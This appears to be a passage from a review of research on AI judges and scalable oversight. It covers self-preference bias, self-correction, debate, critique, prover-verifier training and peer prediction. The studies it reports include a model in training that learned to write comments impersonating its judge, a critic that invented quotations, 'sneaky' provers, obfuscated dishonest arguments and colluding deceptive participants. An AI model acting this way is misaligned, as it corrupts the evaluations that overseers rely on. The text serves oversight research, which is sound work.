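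When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. A model that always chose its own answer, and was right in 96 of 100 such pairs, would choose correctly 96% of the time but miss all four of its mistakes, which are the cases that matter for oversight.

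Stronger models were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite. It compared how often a model preferred its own answers with how often a panel of three other models preferred them. The difference was 42 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But this measure averages over all of a model's answers, and larger models give fewer bad ones, so a larger model can look nearly unbiased overall and still choose its own answer in most of the cases where it is wrong.

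### Separating bias from ordinary error

A model may also choose its own wrong answer because it finds the question hard, not because it favours its own work. A model that got a question wrong will often have trouble judging answers to it, and might have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. For each question where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer and had the judge compare again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

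On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34%, so only 20 of the 54 percentage points depended on whose answer it was. Across 37,448 pairs, an average of 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the control. In about half of the combinations of model and dataset, the remaining preference was no longer statistically significant.

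The control even reversed the result for news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. On one dataset, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time.

Models differ widely around the 10.4% average. Judging from the individual results, the average includes negative values for judges that preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, and these offset cases of real bias. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, 7 of 11 models kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B the preference was 23 points, though the exact size is uncertain because there were only 58 such questions for that model.

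This control affects how a laboratory should fix the problem more than how serious the problem is. A judge that accepts half of its own wrong answers is a poor filter whatever the reason. But if it would accept most of those answers from any author, hiding the author's name will achieve little. The laboratory would then need a more capable judge, or a check that doesn't depend on the judge's knowledge, such as running the code.

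Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried instead to remove differences in quality by pairing answers that had received nearly equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

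Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 23 points. Because self-preference varies by model, a laboratory has to measure it for the judge it plans to use.

Newer models can still show it strongly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that an answer received from its own author with the average rank it received from the other seven judges:

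bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's author.

Bias is measured as the difference between the rank a model gives its own answer and the rank the other judges give that same answer, so a model that writes well doesn't look biased merely for ranking itself first. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was almost three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but its bias was only about one place because the other judges usually ranked its answers highly too.

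Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts, so their results can't show whether the model that wrote an answer judged it more accurately than the other seven judges did. The results also don't show that the models recognised their own writing, since a judge may agree with the treatment its own answer recommends. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions, which suggests that most of the bias comes from the content or style of the answers.

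### Rating the same work in a different place

A reviewer may score its own work too generously even when it isn't choosing between drafts. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches, which are small changes meant to fix a problem in a program, for real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. The models also rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests showed whether it worked.

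The researchers varied where the model rated the patch. In one condition, the model saw the patch in a fresh conversation, as something the user had supplied. In another, it wrote and rated the patch within the same response. In a third, it rated the patch in its next turn, with the patch visible as its own earlier message.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones.

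The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 could let through many more failing patches. Suppose that the ratings of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, and that a laboratory sets its threshold to reject 10% of working patches. It would then catch about 98% of failing patches at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 67% at 0.89. If 60% of all patches fail, the share of failing patches among those it accepts would rise from about 4% to 35%.

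The effect depended on both the structure of the conversation and who had written the patch. When models rated another model's patches in the same positions in the conversation, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-review prompt on stored code from other models would therefore miss the problem. Across their experiments, Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model it had written something did not by itself produce the bias.

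Stated authorship did matter in a more subjective task. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. No model had written the sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

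Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. This analysis excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. When the researchers added labels, selections marked as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and those marked as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

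The difference may arise because code contains evidence about whether it works, while a list of story elements gives a judge little information besides the label. Judging whether a research idea is interesting may be more like the story task. Chae and colleagues did not test scientific work, but hiding the label is an easy precaution.

### Correcting errors while writing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. But a model may leave an error in place because it can't recognise the error, or because it doesn't apply what it knows.

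To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error in two places. In one condition, Tsui inserted a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, into the model's own answer and let the model continue writing. In the other, the same mistake appeared in the user's message. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

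For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, but often didn't use it when the error was in their own answer.

Tsui traces much of the problem to training data. Most of the sample answers used to train ordinary chat models contain no corrections, while those used for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, contain many. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even did better with their own errors. Training one model on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The 2023 result may therefore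 reflect how developers trained models at the time more than a permanent limit.

The 64.5% average covers errors that Tsui had inserted, many of them easy to see. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have had the knowledge to fix more, but the low rate means that moving a draft to a new conversation may leave most of its mistakes in place.

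Models seem less reluctant to accept a correction that someone else supplies. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters. Each draft had a proposed edit that a program had confirmed would fix it. The model that had written the draft chose whether to accept or reject the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family faced the same choice in a new conversation.

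The models rejected 15.3% of valid fixes to their own drafts, while the other models rejected 20.4% of the same fixes. The difference of about 5 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 13 points fewer rejections by the model that wrote the draft to 3 points more. When models rejected a fix to their own draft, they nearly always said that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, not that they preferred the original.

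This test has two important weaknesses. The models deciding in fresh conversations differed a lot in strictness, which makes the comparison less precise. The drafts also came from mid-sized models and had mechanical faults that a program could check, such as a sentence that should be in capitals. Faults like these are easier to accept than a control experiment that undermines one's conclusion. Within these limits, the result suggests that models more often fail to notice their errors than refuse to correct them.

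### Which remedies help with which effect

The three most common remedies are a fresh context, hidden authorship and a judge from another model family. They don't address the same effects.

| Remedy | Self-preference | Self-attribution bias | Self-correction blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Remains, at least in medical answers | Avoids the drop seen with code | Helps with errors the model can recognise |
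| Hidden authorship | Makes little difference in medical answers | Little effect expected on code, more on subjective ratings | No direct test |
| Judge from another family | Avoids it, though a sibling model does not | Avoids it | Avoids it, but the new judge may lack the same knowledge |

Reviewing work in a fresh context takes little effort and should be tried first. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a version in which the reviewing session receives only the finished work and no information about who made it. This removes the sign that the work is the model's own, keeps the reviewer from anchoring on its earlier reasoning, and avoids a long conversation, which can make models less accurate.

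However, a reviewer who sees only the finished text can miss problems. In the wetland case, the reviewer found the unsound conclusion by looking at the code, data and logs. A fresh reviewer should therefore get these files, but not the conversation in which the producer explained and defended its choices.

Hiding authorship helps most when a judge would otherwise rely on the name. *Cross-Context Review* cites an experiment that removed the speakers' identities from debates between models. For one model, a measure of identity-driven bias fell from 0.608 to 0.024. But in the medical rankings, where the names were already missing, the bias was more than one place.

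Hiding names also leaves the writing style intact. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In scientific review, such rewriting may mean that the judge no longer assesses what the producer claimed, which is also a risk when a proof is rewritten into modules.

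Using a judge from another company avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but using a different model from the same company may not. In the medical rankings, models ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. Together with the average bias of 1.22 places, this implies that a judge ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and the other answer from its family about 1.2 places higher. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge of Sol's work would therefore be a weak safeguard. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so even an unrelated judge isn't fully independent.

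Changing how the judge reaches its verdict can also help, but the evidence is mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took a majority vote. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues used the control for ordinary error and found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and the bias of some Qwen models seemed to increase.

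### Evidence from scientific work

Most of these experiments used code, school mathematics or general questions. The closest evidence involving scientific papers comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who checked whether each of the three models on their scoring panel gave more credit to reviews by models from its own company. They found no such pattern in astrophysics or machine learning.

This is reassuring about scoring with an answer key but provides little evidence about judging a new claim. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review.

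Some evidence suggests that models share a preference for AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared papers written by models with similar papers written by people, and all three AI reviewers it tested scored the AI-written papers higher. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the reviewers most favoured the AI paper and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who wrote each paper. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

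Two readers judged each pair, so the result rests on only 17 judgements against 10. The 15 pairs were also the ones where the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so the disagreement over a typical pair is probably smaller. But if AI reviewers do share a preference for AI-written papers, choosing a judge from another company won't remove it. A laboratory would have to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, or with checks that don't depend on the prose, such as rerunning the analysis.

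*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested model judges that scored answers to health questions against a list of specific criteria. Some still overrated their own answers, one small Gemma model by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Splitting a review into narrow questions may therefore help less when the judge has to decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion than when each question has a checkable answer.

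None of these studies repeats the code experiment with scientific claims. Researchers could have a model write a set of data analyses, then rate each one's soundness twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh one. Experts would rerun the analyses to provide the reference labels. A model of similar ability from another company would also rate the analyses, which would help to distinguish errors caused by self-judgement from errors that any comparable judge would make.

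## Experiments with judges weaker than the models they judge

A laboratory can avoid having a model judge its own work by using a different model, but no stronger model exists to check the strongest one's work. The judge has to be an older or smaller model or a person, and any of these may have less information about the claim than the producer has. This case matters most for oversight because the verification gap tends to be smallest when a weak judge assesses a strong producer's work, and people are most tempted to rely on the strongest producers. The producer's answers may also mislead the judge, for instance because its training rewarded answers that merely sounded convincing.

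Researchers have proposed several ways to make up for the judge's weakness. Most have capable models do the difficult part of the checking, so the judge only has to decide a simpler question.

### How the methods work

For example, a judge might need help to assess the statistics behind the wetland paper's claim that satellite embeddings improve the matching of wetlands.

In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The judge is in much the same position as someone who asks a chatbot for an answer and then asks it to justify that answer. Researchers mainly use consultancy to compare with debate, and they usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When people played the consultants, many of the judges' errors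 arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A fairer comparison is *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own answer.

In *critique*, a second model lists flaws for the judge to check. For example, it might point out that shuffled embeddings changed the score as much as the real ones did, a flaw that is much easier to confirm than to find.

In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides for a fixed number of rounds, each replying to the other's earlier arguments, and the judge picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

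*Prover-verifier training* changes how the producer writes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Kirchner and colleagues developed in 2024. A capable model, the prover, learns to support its solutions with reasoning that a smaller model, the verifier, can check accurately. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that look right, which gives the verifier practice at rejecting them. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers. The method rewards reasoning that is easy to check, so it is less useful when the evidence for a claim is too long or too technical for the verifier to follow.

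*Peer prediction* scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict what other models will say, so it doesn't need a verdict.

### The theory of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their argument depends on narrowing a disagreement until the judge can settle it. Suppose a producer presents a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The producer splits the calculation in two, and the opponent picks the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. If the calculation contains a mistake and the opponent always picks the faulty half, the producer loses.

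In complexity theory, a judge working from a single written proof can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an astronomically long time.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final step right. If the debaters' computing power is limited, a dishonest one can win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges,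 and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these assertions is false but can't tell which, and so loses the debate despite being right.

This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which also arose unintentionally in an earlier experiment. A long proof or data analysis could have the same problem if one of its hundreds of steps is wrong and no debater can find the error.

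In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, however much the opponent has. The debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, which loses much of the benefit of examining only the disputed part.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep that benefit. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The prover gains only if the label is correct, and its gain is proportional to the size of the error.

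Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover tries the same trick on that subclaim, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding a mistake that neither model can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit the prover's gain in this way on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

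An honest prover wins only if it can answer every question into which it splits the claim and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. For example, suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 50, so an error rate of 1% per step could overturn the conclusion up to half the time.

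The method is therefore better suited to a review that weighs many studies than to a long chain of deductions. When no stable argument is available, the method rejects the claim even if the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety, but a laboratory that used the method could lose correct results. The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as a debate gets longer. With d levels of subclaims, the guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. Noise in real training could easily obscure a reward that small.

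A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem. The error came from the original definition of stability.

### Debate in practice

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, reports the best-known positive result. Two models debated which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could see only what they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges that were weaker models chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

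The judges in this test lacked access to a passage, which is different from lacking ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also see the passage, so some of the gain probably came from finding the right quotation.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, as well as on questions about passages the judge couldn't see. Debate again beat consultancy, though by a smaller margin. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

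Debate can also help people judge claims they already have strong opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to either two AI advisers on opposite sides (debate) or one adviser (consultancy). Accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points higher with debate. On the COVID-19 claims, it was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, although this difference could be due to chance.

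The researchers also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants and had it judge the same kind of debate. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The improvement doesn't seem to come from imitating people more closely, since in debates the persona judges agreed with the human judges on 66.1% of claims, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. GPT-4o was also the debater, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

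The experiment most relevant to science is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

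People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of those who had a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate figures are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. That improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

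Combining the votes of groups of people after the debate, with more weight on confident votes, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having group members discuss the debate before voting made almost no difference.

The results for AI judges varied much more:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.5 |
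| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. Most of the models answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, so debaters on the false side had more correct answers to overturn than debaters on the true side had wrong answers to fix. A judge of new research wouldn't start with mostly correct answers.

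To imitate a misinformed judge, Carro and colleagues also put false beliefs into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may simply have been following their instructions, which is different from having learned a mistake in training.

Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A laboratory that wants several opinions on a paper should therefore use different models, and it's probably safer to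 collect their verdicts separately than to require a consensus.

### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their sides. A critic that can agree with the model proposing an answer is closer to a reviewer, and Elasky and colleagues tested such a critic on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, the critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

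The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judges' macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, rose by 7 to 16 points. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. In one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%, so a critic can help a judge that can rarely find the answer itself.

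Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Neither condition held where debate failed. The researchers reviewed some of the correct verdicts gpt-oss-20B gave as judge. It had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancy but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates, where it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

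These conditions are a plausible hypothesis more than an established rule, because they are based on only five pairings. But a laboratory can easily test for them before it relies on a critic. It would also save money by using only the critic's first statement, which produced nearly all of the benefit. The rebuttals made no measurable difference.

A critique's usefulness also depends on whether it identifies the real flaw. A judge who rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason is right by luck, but most debate experiments would count this as a success. FindTheFlaws makes it possible to detect such cases. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, including Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its flaws.

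Recchia and colleagues asked models both to decide whether a solution was flawed and to identify the flaw. The best model identified the right error in 69% of the flawed solutions that experts had written for graduate-level science questions. On the same questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but noticeably worse at explaining why. On a set of medical questions, the best model identified 80% of the errors and a clinician identified 34%, so people may already be weaker judges than models on these questions. Combining several clinicians' opinions might have raised the human score.

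Models had the most trouble with bad arguments for true conclusions. In one programming test, each argument reached the right verdict on a piece of code but gave wrong reasons. The best model found the problem in 40% of cases and the human experts in 26%, partly because the experts often disagreed about what the problem was. This is worrying for science, where a plausible conclusion can easily distract a reviewer from a flawed analysis.

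Recchia and colleagues tested how well models from 2024 and 2025 criticised solutions. They did not test whether the criticism helped a weaker judge, but their dataset is meant for such experiments. It has the expert labels these experiments need, and on several tasks the models differ enough in ability for a weaker one to judge a stronger one.

### Debate as training

A critic may be more valuable during training than afterwards, because during training the producer can gradually learn what a weak judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and earned more reward the less the judge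 believed the solution.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate, and the model learned to write comments impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. The difference between the first two peaks is small, but without a critic the model's accuracy then fell, and a laboratory with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

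The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. Even then, it objected to trivial ambiguities in the problems, and when the researchers weakened the judge further, it invented quotations. Letting the producer reply to the critic offset much of the weaker judge's disadvantage. A word limit is a crude solution for science, because explaining a subtle confounder can easily take more than 150 words.

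### Scoring answers without a judge

In all these methods, the judge still has to understand part of the argument. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried to avoid this with peer prediction, which economists developed to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. A small model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely another participant's answer is, first without and then with the answer that is being scored:

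score = log P(other answer | scored answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose models A, B and C each explain why a chemical reaction slows down. The predictor initially gives B's explanation a probability of 20%. After reading A's explanation, it raises this to 60%, so A scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1. After reading C's misleading explanation instead, it lowers the probability to 10%, so C scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.7. The predictor doesn't have to judge which explanation is right to produce these scores. A participant's total is the sum of its scores over the other participants.

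Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, with participants instructed to answer either honestly or deceptively. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than an ordinary model judge, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

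The method even worked better as the difference in size grew. The researchers think this is because a weaker predictor can work out less of the answer alone and depends more on what it has just read, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score. The scores can also serve as a training reward. Using scores from a predictor with only 135 million parameters, the researchers restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through training on deceptive answers.

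The mathematical guarantee assumes that all participants and predictors have the same expectations about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied group can partly replace this assumption. Honesty is then the best strategy for each participant as long as the others are honest too, but the guarantee doesn't cover participants that deceive together. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half the group, though this was less of a problem with a much smaller predictor.

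Shared mistakes could cause the same problem without deception. If most models have learned the same outdated result, an answer that repeats it will help predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed participant can often predict where others will go wrong, but its answer would have to convey those likely mistakes to the predictor.

Peer prediction is also better at comparing models than at judging individual claims. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was only 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and negative with one of 7 billion, though correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. Scores averaged over a whole subject agreed better with accuracy in mathematics and biology, where the correlations were about 0.8, but in the humanities the correlation was close to zero. The method might therefore help a laboratory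 notice that a model has become less honest about biology, but not decide whether a particular biology paper is right.

### From questions to research claims

The main example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, is an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would find such a project very hard to judge. Judges in the experiments so far had much simpler tasks. They chose between two short statements or decided whether an answer to a set problem was right, and the researchers always knew the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also expose hidden assumptions and confounding factors in scientific proposals, but they didn't test this.

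The results should carry over best to disputes about a paper that the judge can settle by looking something up. In the wetland case, a critic with access to the logs could have shown a weaker judge which few numbers to compare, much as the debaters in the story experiments helped by finding the right passage. This approach only works if both the critic and the judge can see the artefacts. The critic cannot quote a failed analysis if the producer has left out both the analysis and its logs.

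Debate is less promising when the critic shares the producer's misconception. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong answers, not by inventing objections. Assigning one debater to argue the opposite side forces it to object, but it may still not know what is wrong with the answer.

Research claims also rarely have one clearly right side. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so a judge can eventually dismiss a critic that attacks a correct one. But almost every empirical study has a small sample, an imperfect measure or an untested assumption, and a critic can attack any of these without saying anything false. A weak judge might then reject most sound papers. To avoid this, it would have to judge whether a real flaw is serious enough to undermine the conclusion, and a critic rewarded for winning has no incentive to help.

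## Judging proposals and novelty, where experts disagree

It is usually a matter of expert opinion whether a flaw is serious enough to undermine a study, whether a research plan is sound, and whether an idea is new or worth pursuing. A proposal has no completed experiment to rerun and no planted error for a judge to find. The only reference labels are expert opinions, and experts often disagree.

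Disagreement among experts makes a judge's score hard to interpret. A model that contradicts an expert about a proposal may have poor judgement, but the expert may also be wrong, or the question may have no right answer. Laboratories still need such judgements, because an AI system can propose far more experiments than anyone can run, and a bad choice of project can waste months.

### How often safety researchers agree

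*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about proposals, then used the clearest cases to test models. The study started from 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who first scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

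Two researchers working alone preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion in pairs did not improve agreement overall, and afterwards researchers agreed with those outside their pair 49% of the time. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

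Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a model sort the causes of disagreement. Misreadings, confusing text, an ambiguous question or ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37%, and more careful reading could have prevented many of these. An experiment could settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but not the 21% in which the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

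For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Few other researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team combined separate scores from researchers outside the discussion to estimate human agreement at 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

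Agreement of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the labels are right. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

By this formula, 77% agreement means each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement means about 62%. A perfect judge would therefore score about 87% on the final benchmark, but only about 62% if the labels were the researchers' first impressions, which would make it very hard to tell an excellent judge from a mediocre one.

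The formula is too optimistic if researchers share mistakes, for instance because they follow the same fashion. They would then agree often and still be wrong. The formula also doesn't apply to disagreements about what matters, where neither researcher has to be mistaken.

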